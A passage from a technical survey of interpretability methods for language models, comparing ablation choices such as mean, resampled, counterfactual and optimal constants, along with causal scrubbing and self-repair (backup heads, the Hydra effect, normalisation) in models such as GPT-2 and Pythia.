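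*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in newer models. It selects circuits using values from altered prompts. When its circuits for completing Python documentation were tested with mean values instead, those in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored zero, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

Researchers also have to choose how to alter the prompt. Sheng and Fu (2026) point out in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that swapping the two names may make different heads seem necessary than changing the sentence template does. This fits Miller and colleagues' conclusion well, because each alteration leaves different information untouched.

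But their conclusion does not explain all of their results. Means and resampled values both preserve what the sentences have in common, yet they gave different scores. Using more sentences only makes a mean more accurate, and averaging before or after calculating percentages only changes how the results are summarised, without requiring another run of the model. Neither change gives the model a different task.

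Some of these choices are better justified than others. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and should ablate at specific positions if the circuit specifies them. By that standard, the score of well over 100% is stronger evidence against the name-completion circuit than the 87% is for it.

### Different wordings, different circuits

The circuit's score also depended on which name came first. Researchers call the original example ABBA because the names appear in the order Mary, John, John, Mary once the model has added "Mary". If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the order is BABA. Miller and colleagues found higher faithfulness for BABA, although both orders belong to the same task.

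Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, may have found the reason. They traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method finds a circuit by working out which earlier signals make each head attend where it does, rather than by ablating components. The circuits in GPT-2 small split cleanly into one cluster for ABBA and one for BABA, and the 15 wordings made little difference. In Pythia-160M, wording mattered more than the order of the names.

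Both of GPT-2's clusters use name mover 9.9, but the head receives very different signals in each. In BABA sentences, four other heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair. In ABBA sentences the right name comes first, so this signal cannot work, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. Still, two prompts can depend on the same head for different reasons, and a score for removing that head would not show this.

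Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of the task works on another. They mainly used an automated method that estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, but for GPT-2 small they also ablated the connections directly. They kept the top 5% of connections and measured faithfulness, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The results from direct ablation were as follows:

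| Circuit found on | Tested on ABBA | Tested on BABA |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The ABBA circuit loses much of its faithfulness on BABA sentences, but the BABA circuit works on both sentence types. The BABA circuit may contain most of what the model needs for ABBA sentences as well, so the ABBA circuit's drop in faithfulness does not prove that the model has two separate mechanisms.

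Circuits failed to transfer between sentences with names and sentences with "Person X" and "Person Y" in their place. With direct ablation, the circuit for names scored 0.62 on letters, compared with 0.90 for the letters circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.65 on names, compared with 0.94 for the names circuit. With the gradient-based method, the two circuits shared only 30% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same set of sentences.

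Low overlap between circuits is weaker evidence by itself. Wu and colleagues found that different templates activate different circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on all three tasks they examined, including name completion. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, they doubt anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for it. Makou and colleagues were more cautious after extracting 75 copying circuits from prompts with common or rare tokens. The circuits contained different connections but worked on one another's prompts. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

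To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. The tests correctly found that the two rules used different components. The copying circuits therefore probably did share a mechanism, and the circuit search had chosen among interchangeable connections. The circuits for names and letters are not interchangeable in this way, because each worked noticeably worse on the other's prompts.

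Even a circuit that scores well on every version of a task may combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing name-completion prompts with repeated sequences of names, which GPT-2 small has to continue. They used the gradient-based method to find one circuit for the mixture, which scored 0.63 on both tasks. A circuit found only on the repeated sequences scored 0.60 on those but −0.47 on name completion, which is worse than ablating the entire model.

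## Replacing a part with its least harmful constant

The name-completion circuit's score depended on which values replaced the removed parts. Li and Janson argue that the choice should follow from what researchers want to know, which is the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without the part. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the part's output with the constant that harms performance least.

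The wording of the question limits which replacements are allowed. "The model" means that only the part's output may change, while every weight stays fixed. "Without this part" means that the replacement must carry no information about the current input. Li and Janson call such replacements total ablations, which include zero, the mean and resampled values but not counterfactual values. "Best" means that only the least harmful total ablation counts. Every total ablation removes all of the part's information, so the lost information cannot explain why one does more damage than another.

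### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make later layers respond as they would to a different input. The inserted information may also conflict with information from other parts and cause internal activity that never occurred in training.

They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one part to tell them apart. The intact model gives the right answer a probability of 1. If the part's information disappeared, the model should ideally give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the part instead supplies its value for the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

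The gap remains large with less extreme numbers. Suppose the intact model gives the right answer 99% probability. Dividing the probability equally then has an effect of 0.64. Resampling supplies the wrong input's value half of the time, with an effect of 4.50, so its average effect is 2.25. Spoofing accounts for over two thirds of that average.

Spoofing differs from putting the model in an off-distribution state. In this example, the part often produces the resampled value, yet that value gives the rest of the model wrong information. Li and Janson also point out that almost any ablation creates an unusual combination of activations, because the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values. This does no harm if later layers respond to the new combination as they did to the original.

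### Finding the constant

For a part A, the optimal ablation effect is

Δ_opt(A) = min over a of E[ L(M with A set to a, M) ]

where E is the average over the task's inputs and L is the KL divergence between the predictions of the ablated and intact models. The constant a is usually a list of numbers, because most parts output a vector.

No formula gives the best constant for a real network, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They start with the part's mean output on the task and run the model on a small batch of inputs with this constant in place. They calculate how the loss would change if each number in the constant rose slightly, adjust each number a little to lower the loss, and repeat with new inputs. The search may miss the best constant, in which case the measured effect is larger than the true minimum.

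The mean is a sensible starting point. If everything after the part were linear and the loss were a squared distance, the mean would be the best constant. Real networks are highly nonlinear, so the best constant may be far from the mean.

The proof that no total ablation can have a smaller effect is short:

1. Any total ablation draws its replacement value from some distribution that does not depend on the input. For zero and the mean, this distribution contains a single value.
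2. Let g(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the replacement is a. Because the replacement and the input are independent, the effect of the ablation is the average of g(a) over the values it draws.
3. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, and the smallest possible g(a) is Δ_opt.

The second step fails for counterfactual values, since each input then gets its own replacement, which may carry useful information about it.

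Li and Janson conclude that any damage another total ablation does beyond Δ_opt is entirely due to spoofing. Δ_opt may still include some spoofing, because a part that always supplies strong and exact information may have no neutral value.

### Six replacement values compared

Li and Janson measured the effect of removing each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on the name-completion task. As a benchmark, they used counterfactual prompts with different, randomly chosen names. These prompts leave most of the sentence unchanged, so they should introduce few contradictions.

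| Replacement value | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share of this one, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

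By this account, spoofing causes about 89% of the zero-ablation effect for the median component, and two thirds of the mean-ablation effect. The replacement value also affects which components seem important, since the zero-ablation ranking agrees much less with the benchmark than the ranking with optimal constants.

The benchmark is also imperfect, because a random name can mislead the model too. Optimal and counterfactual effects are similar for the median component, but the average counterfactual effect is over eight times the average optimal effect. The two methods must therefore disagree strongly about some components, and a high rank correlation does not show which method measures the size of the effect correctly.

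Sometimes the replacement value hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to give answers one higher than the true sum. Removing the relevant heads lowered its accuracy on this task to 0% and made it answer every sum normally, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the input.

### Circuits and stored facts

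Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to search for circuits among the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Their search gives each connection a coefficient α between 0 and 1, and passes on

α × original value + (1 − α) × constant

It then adjusts the coefficients and the constants together, with a penalty for keeping connections. For name completion, circuits of 1,000 connections had a 32% lower loss with optimal constants than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. The proof gives reason to expect an advantage over means and resampled values, but Li and Janson put their method at a disadvantage by using the same constant at every token position, while the means varied by position.

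Resampling did much less harm on a second task, in which the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Those prompts all follow one template, so a resampled value comes from a word with the same role. The name-completion prompts follow several templates, so the value may come from a different kind of word. The difference supports the idea that spoofing causes much of the damage from resampling.

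Researchers had identified circuits for both tasks by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuits of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuit's for names and 42% lower for years. With the other replacement values, circuits smaller than the manual ones had losses 84 to 85% lower for names and 70 to 84% lower for years. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the other values unfairly penalise good circuits. Their argument assumes that the manual circuits are nearly right, which is doubtful for name completion. Fitted constants may also narrow the gap between good and bad circuits by compensating for what each one lacks.

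The last application is locating where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Like Zhang and Nanda, Li and Janson disrupted the subject of each prompt and then restored the original outputs of some layers. But they replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant instead of adding noise. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts, so that restoring layers would recover as much of the right answer's probability as possible, and tested it on the rest.

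| | Noise | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer (30.6% when intact) | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Highest recovery from five attention layers at the last token | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average recovery around layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The constant removed more information than the noise did, because noise leaves a blurred version of the subject. It also separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly. The high peak partly reflects the fitting objective, but the low recovery in the middle layers does not, so the sharper contrast is probably real.

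### Why some researchers want the extra damage

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defends resampling as a way to test explanations of how a network works. A researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. If the explanation implies that two inputs are equivalent for a part, swapping the part's outputs between those inputs should not affect performance.

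Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results and part C is irrelevant. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Start with an input such as (5, 6, 7). D should report "yes", so pick a random input for which D should also report "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
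2. Calculate D's output for that input, but take A's output from a random input whose first number is greater than 3, and B's from a random input whose second number is not.
3. Take C's output from any input.

Redwood Research repeats this many times and scores the result on a scale where 0% is the loss with shuffled labels and 100% is the loss of the intact model. It tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The explanation recovered 88% of performance when it included details about two of the three important heads, 84% when it included details about the third head instead, and 72% when it included both sets of details. A simple account of induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, recovered only 35%. Adding several pathways to the account raised this to 86%.

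Redwood Research wants to know whether a part carries information relevant to the task. Resampling preserves the normal range of the part's outputs and breaks only their connection to the current input. If the explanation wrongly dismisses a part, the resampled values will give later layers misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing, and performance will drop. That drop is useful evidence of the mistake, and a constant chosen to do the least damage would hide some of it.

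The two sides differ on networks trained with dropout. Such a network might normally use part A but have learned to use part B whenever A outputs zero. Setting A to zero then does almost no damage, while resampling A does a lot, because later layers use the false value. Li and Janson consider zero an accurate way to measure deletion in such networks, and the network can do without A. But the low score does not show that A normally determines the answer.

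Resampling can also produce misleading results. Makou and colleagues found that copying circuits worked slightly better on prompts whose tokens were about as common as the tokens in the prompts used to find the circuits. This advantage was significant in all five models when they replaced activations with resampled values, but in none when they used means. They conclude that the advantage came from the resampled values rather than from real specialisation.

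Redwood Research acknowledges that a false explanation can pass causal scrubbing. For example, an explanation may score too well if it ignores parts of the network that suppress the correct answer. One of the method's authors later wrote of its scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." According to another comment from the team, the results led it to abandon interpretability research a few months later.

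### Can a fitted constant flatter the model?

Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely in complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has eight backup name mover heads for the task they studied, so their argument is not very reassuring.

Some of their other choices limit the problem. They measure loss against the intact model's predictions, so a constant cannot lower the loss by correcting the model's mistakes. They also restrict each head's constant to values the head could write to the residual stream.

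Another of their experiments tests this concern more directly. To see how early the model has the information it needs for its prediction, they replaced the outputs of all later attention layers at the last token with fitted constants. They then disturbed the activity in an earlier layer and compared how the predictions of the modified and full models changed. The modified model's changes matched the full model's better than those of the tuned lens, a trained linear map that also predicts the model's output from an intermediate layer. The constants therefore seem to preserve more of the model's normal computation than the tuned lens does, though this does not rule out exploitation in other tasks.

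Fitting constants is itself a mild form of retraining since, as Amjad and colleagues noted for neurons, replacing a part with a constant amounts to deleting it and adjusting a bias. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this equivalence to turn GPT-2 small into models for single tasks with up to 82.77% fewer parameters. Optimal ablation trains the bias as well, which places it between ordinary ablation and full retraining:

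effect after retraining ≤ effect with the best constant ≤ effect with zero, the mean or a resampled value

This holds if all the effects use the same loss and retraining can adjust the biases.

Removing a single head adds few trainable numbers, but a circuit search fits constants for every component. In GPT-2 small, these constants total about 19,000 numbers, compared with over 100 million weights. Li and Janson decided against a separate constant for each connection because this might increase the model's computing capacity. Fitting constants for random circuits of the same size would help show how much of a circuit's score comes from the fitting.

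### Results in later studies

In the interpretability benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared circuits found with different replacement values. They found the circuits with a fast gradient-based search and scored them by how far their faithfulness was from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower scores are better.

| Values used to find the circuit | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
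|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| None (random circuit) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Optimal constants were little better than means for name completion, but clearly better for multiple choice. The comparison favours counterfactual values, because Mueller and colleagues also used them to test the circuits. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants before searching for circuits, instead of adjusting both together as Li and Janson did. Even so, they report that optimal ablation takes too long in larger models.

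*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) offers a cheaper approximation for pruning. It treats the loss as a quadratic function of a unit's output, which gives the best constant directly:

c = Σ h·a / Σ h − Σ g / Σ h

Here a is the unit's output on each input, g is the slope of the loss and h is its curvature. The first term is a mean that gives more weight to inputs where the loss curves more sharply. The second term shifts that mean in the direction that lowers the loss. The method then removes the units whose best constants do the least damage. A best-case score suits this use because whoever deletes a unit can choose the constant that replaces it.

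Other researchers have mentioned optimal ablation without adopting it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) sets attention heads to zero, treats large effects only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal, and leaves optimal ablation for future work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value but uses it for its main experiments, which it repeats with mean values.

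### Is the least damage the right measure?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that zeros, means and resampled values all disturb a part by an amount that the researcher does not control. They compare pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false, and define the dose of a replacement value v as

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where a is the part's value on the original prompt, a′ its value on the partner prompt and m the midpoint between them. A dose of 1 leaves the original value in place, 0 removes the difference between the prompts and −1 supplies the partner's value.

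With invented values of a = 4 and a′ = 0, replacing the part's output with zero gives a dose of −1. With a = 4 and a′ = 3, the same replacement gives −7, far beyond the partner's value. A fitted constant has the same problem. A constant of 2 is exactly neutral for the first pair but gives a dose of −3 for the second. The best constant is therefore a compromise across inputs, and it may still push the model toward a wrong answer on many of them. Ahmad and colleagues instead set the same dose for every pair and calculate the replacement value that gives it. This requires a matching prompt for every input, which can be hard to construct because adding even a single word such as "not" shifts every later token.

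Some researchers look for the most harmful way to remove a part instead of the least harmful. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) counts a piece of a weight matrix as fully unimportant on an input only if removing any amount of it leaves the output unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests this by removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces, and by using gradient ascent to find the combination that does the most damage. A piece that passes this test should be safe to ignore on that input, whereas a near-zero optimal ablation effect shows only that the model can do without a part if the right constant replaces it.

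## Networks that compensate for removed parts

After an ablation, later components receive different inputs and may change their outputs in ways that partly make up for the loss. The best-known case of this self-repair is GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the circuit's three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because the eight backup name movers roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

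Measuring self-repair requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use a head's direct effect. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can calculate how much each head adds directly to the logit of the right token. If no later component reacted, removing the head would lower the logit by that amount. Any difference counts as self-repair:

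self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This is a net figure, since some later components may also perform worse without the head.

### The Hydra effect

The backup heads were found in one small model on one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They compared each layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer with the damage caused by replacing the layer's output with what it produced on other prompts.

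For most prompts and layers, the damage from removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer also takes information away from the layers after it. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

McGrath and colleagues then recorded how each later layer's direct effect changed after an ablation. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

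The balance between weaker opposition and takeover by other heads shifted with depth. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation was most predictable, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in later compensation. Almost all of that compensation came from the MLP layers, so it was mainly due to weaker opposition, and other heads took over very little.

A toy model shows why this distinction matters. Suppose a part x normally has the value u, and the output is x plus the response f of a later part. Setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged in both of these networks:

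- Erasure: f = −x. The later part cancels whatever x writes, so the output is always 0.
- Self-repair: f is 0 while x has its normal value and u otherwise. The later part supplies whatever is missing, so the output is always u.

Ablation gives x a score of zero both in the first network, where x never affects the output, and in the second, where x produces the entire output when the network is intact.

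It is unclear why networks learn to repair themselves, since nobody removes their layers in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout led GPT-2 small to develop backup components. Chinchilla also repairs itself but was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that tolerate such failures.

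### Repair on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads and tested the models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, to avoid measuring mostly noise.

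Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete. It also varied so much from token to token that a head's average self-repair was a poor guide to the amount on any single prediction. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda found repair even after removing heads from the last layer of Pythia-1B, although they had expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of it. In this model, each block's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so no head or MLP layer comes after the last heads. The only step left is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its overall size.

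Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, possibly because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In an invented example, the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's direct effect.

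How often this happens depends on the replacement value. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Zeroing a last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been increasing it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation causes perhaps 30% of self-repair.

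Researchers have traced some of this compensation to small sets of neurons in the MLP layers. These neurons counteract the output of an earlier attention head, and they do so less when that head is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts, so a researcher cannot identify them once and then correct every ablation score.

### Finding backups by removing the main parts first

If backups matter only after damage, it makes sense to look for them in a damaged network. The method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, starts from a known set of main parts and scores every other component u as follows:

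score(u) = size of u's ablation effect without the main parts − size of u's ablation effect with them

They measure size by squaring the change in each possible next token's logit, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. This measure does not require knowing the right answer. The subtraction removes the importance u already had, so a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero.

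Their proof that scores from the intact model can miss a backup uses an invented network with the output

output = q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 when the main part is present and 0 when it is missing, and b is defined the same way for the backup.

1. In the intact network, q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Removing b has no effect, and neither does changing it slightly.
2. Add an irrelevant part n that is just as active as b but does not appear in the formula. Removing or changing n has no effect either.
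3. Any score based only on a part's activity, its gradient and its single ablation effect in the intact network must therefore be the same for b and n.
4. Once the main part is missing, q is 0 and the output equals b. Removing b now destroys the performance, while removing n still does nothing.

The backups in GPT-2 small already contributed 0.57 before any damage, so scores from the intact model could detect them to some extent. Gong and colleagues tested several scores on the 141 heads other than the name movers. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

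| Score | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Change in direct contribution to the right name over the wrong one | 0.971 |

The last method does slightly better, but it requires both names and closely resembles how Wang and colleagues originally characterised the backups. A ranking with an AUC of 0.941 can also still place non-backup heads near the top, because only eight of the 141 heads are backups.

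A matched control supports the method. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead, the AUC fell to 0.40. Similar damage elsewhere did not make the backups more important, so the effect depended on which heads were missing.

Freezing other heads at their intact outputs while removing the name movers prevented those heads from compensating. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, compared with 0.90 for the eight heads with the highest scores and 0.27 for eight random heads. The original list of backups may therefore be incomplete.

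The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to the repair, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the method to complete circuits that continue repeated sequences. The heads it selected always did better than random heads, but in three of the models they did no better than the next-strongest heads of the same type.

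### Every ablation as a dose

Removing a part completely gives only two measurements, one before and one after, which cannot show whether a later component switches on at some level of damage or responds in proportion from the start. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the damage gradually, using the dose described earlier, which runs from 1 (signal intact) to −1 (signal reversed).

One study examined how four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The study set the core to a chosen dose and measured the contribution E of units in later layers. E is how much the model's preference for the right verdict falls when a unit takes the value it would have on the opposite statement, so it is positive for units that support the right verdict and negative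 for units that oppose it.

The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + gain × dose

"Own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the gain is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay. One neuron in Mistral-7B has an own contribution of about −0.39 and a gain of about −0.40, which gives these values:

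| Dose | State of the core | Neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −0.79 |
| 0 | Signal removed | −0.39 |
| −1 | Signal reversed | +0.01 |

Removing the core's signal raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40. This increase would count as self-repair in an ordinary ablation study, but at a dose of 0 the neuron still pushes the output away from the correct verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They counted 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays, as following the law. To count, a unit had to have a gain reliably different from zero, which shows that it responds to the core but not that the response is linear. To test linearity, they fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance,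 depending on the model, but curves with a quadratic term had about a sixth of the error. The response is therefore smooth but only approximately linear, and it levels off beyond a dose of −1.

They repeated the experiment on name completion in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the circuit come late enough to respond, and seven of them followed the law: five backup heads, the third name mover and negative name mover 10.7. All seven had negative gains. Head 10.7 had the strongest, at −0.886, and the next strongest was −0.127.

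Two of the other three heads, both backups, hardly responded. The third, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response. The curve became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, apparently because 11.10 receives much of its information about the core through 10.7.

Uneven doses could also explain why self-repair looks so noisy. If a researcher replaces the core's value with its value on a random statement, half of the replacements come from statements with the same verdict and roughly preserve the signal, while the other half reverse it. But Rushing and Nanda observed the noise in ordinary text, which has no opposite prompts to define a dose, so this explanation is untested there.

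### Recruitment or release

Gong and colleagues describe parts that become active when the network is damaged. Ahmad and colleagues describe parts that exert a constant opposition, which damage releases, and argue that the apparent repair is just these parts doing what they always do.

The two accounts overlap, because a counterweight is any unit whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls, and backups fit that definition. The backup in the proof contributes 1 − q. If q could fall gradually from 1 to 0, this backup would follow the dose law exactly, with an own contribution of 1 and a gain of −1. Another Mistral neuron comes close to this in practice. Its fitted line gives it a contribution of 0.002 in the intact model, where it is almost dormant, and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. It counts as a counterweight even though it never opposes the right verdict.

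Freezing heads at their intact outputs doesn't distinguish backup heads from opposing heads either. The damage grows in both cases, because a backup head stays inactive and an opposing head keeps its opposing output.

The accounts disagree about whether some parts respond only after a threshold. Most of the evidence favours a gradual response. The backups' response grew with each of the three name movers that Gong and colleagues removed, and the dose experiments also found smooth changes. But the dose experiments predicted averages over hundreds of prompts, and a neuron that switched on at a different dose for each prompt could also produce a smooth average. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out parts that become active only after damage.

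They also found that the alignment between the core's output weights and a unit's input weights predicted the size of the unit's gain, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. So the connection exists before any damage. This fits their account well, but a backup would also need such a connection to detect that the main part is missing.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measure both kinds of repair in the same experiment. They zero the heads that retrieve the right name and divide the result as follows:

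remaining damage = lost direct contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

Released suppression comes from heads that normally lower the score of the predicted name and lower it less after the removal. The backup response is the net change in every other head and MLP layer. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Released suppression accounted for 0.32, the backup response for 0.51 and normalisation for the remaining 0.14. The share due to released suppression may be higher, because the backup response would also include any MLP neurons that lower the name's score less after the removal.

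In another experiment, they separated the mechanisms more clearly by blocking the retrieval heads' output in the Pythia models from reaching selected later heads, while the rest of the network still received it. The suppressing heads suppressed less, much as they do after a full ablation, but the backups hardly changed. Suppressing heads therefore seem to respond directly to the loss of the signal, whereas backups respond to wider changes in the network. Both mechanisms probably exist, and the effect of a single ablation can combine them.

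### The share due to normalisation

Rushing and Nanda's estimate is possibly 30%, while Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they examined. These results may not conflict, because the two experiments damage the network differently. Deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with one from an opposite statement need not. Ahmad and colleagues agree that experiments with deletions have to control for normalisation. They checked only one unit in each of three models.

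They have another good argument, though. Normalisation multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it cannot turn opposition into support. But several of their units did change from one to the other when the dose was high enough.

Other deletion experiments give intermediate figures. In GPT-2 XL, normalisation accounted for about 14% of the repair after ten heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation scale in GPT-2 small at its value in the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Freezing it also raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, because the growth of the other heads had depended more on normalisation. Normalisation's share of the repair varies with the model and the type of damage, and freezing the scale is a simple way to remove its effect from any score.

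### Repair in larger models

Self-repair would be easier to correct for if every model restored the same share of the damage. Gupta and colleagues tested whether they do, using six Pythia models that had trained on the same data in the same order. Removing the same number of heads does more damage in some models than in others, so they adjusted each ablation to cause a direct loss of about 0.8 logits. They chose these settings using one set of name-completion prompts and tested them on 2,000 new ones. All figures below are in logits.

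| Parameters | Direct loss | Released suppression | Other heads | MLP layers and normalisation | Remaining damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
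| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models compensated for the entire drop in logit difference and ended slightly above their original value. In the three larger ones, 54 to 68% of the drop remained. An ordinary ablation would therefore have made these heads look useless in the smaller models and important in the larger ones, although the heads' direct contributions were similar.

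The source of the repair also varied within this family. In the smallest model, it came mainly from released suppression, while in the next two it came almost entirely from other heads.

Larger models have less suppression to release. The suppression was about 1.1 logits in the smallest model (25% of its logit difference) but only 0.2 logits (5%) in the largest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers and then correct the excess, while larger models need less correction. In saved versions from earlier in training, the excess and the suppression broadly rose and fell together, but the researchers did not test whether changing one affected the other.

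Backups remain active in large models even though their net effect is small. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the other heads together restored only 0.07 logits, yet freezing the heads that responded most increased the damage by about 0.30. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response in this model, but only one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues think a response spread over so many heads may include changes that cancel one another, which would explain the small total.

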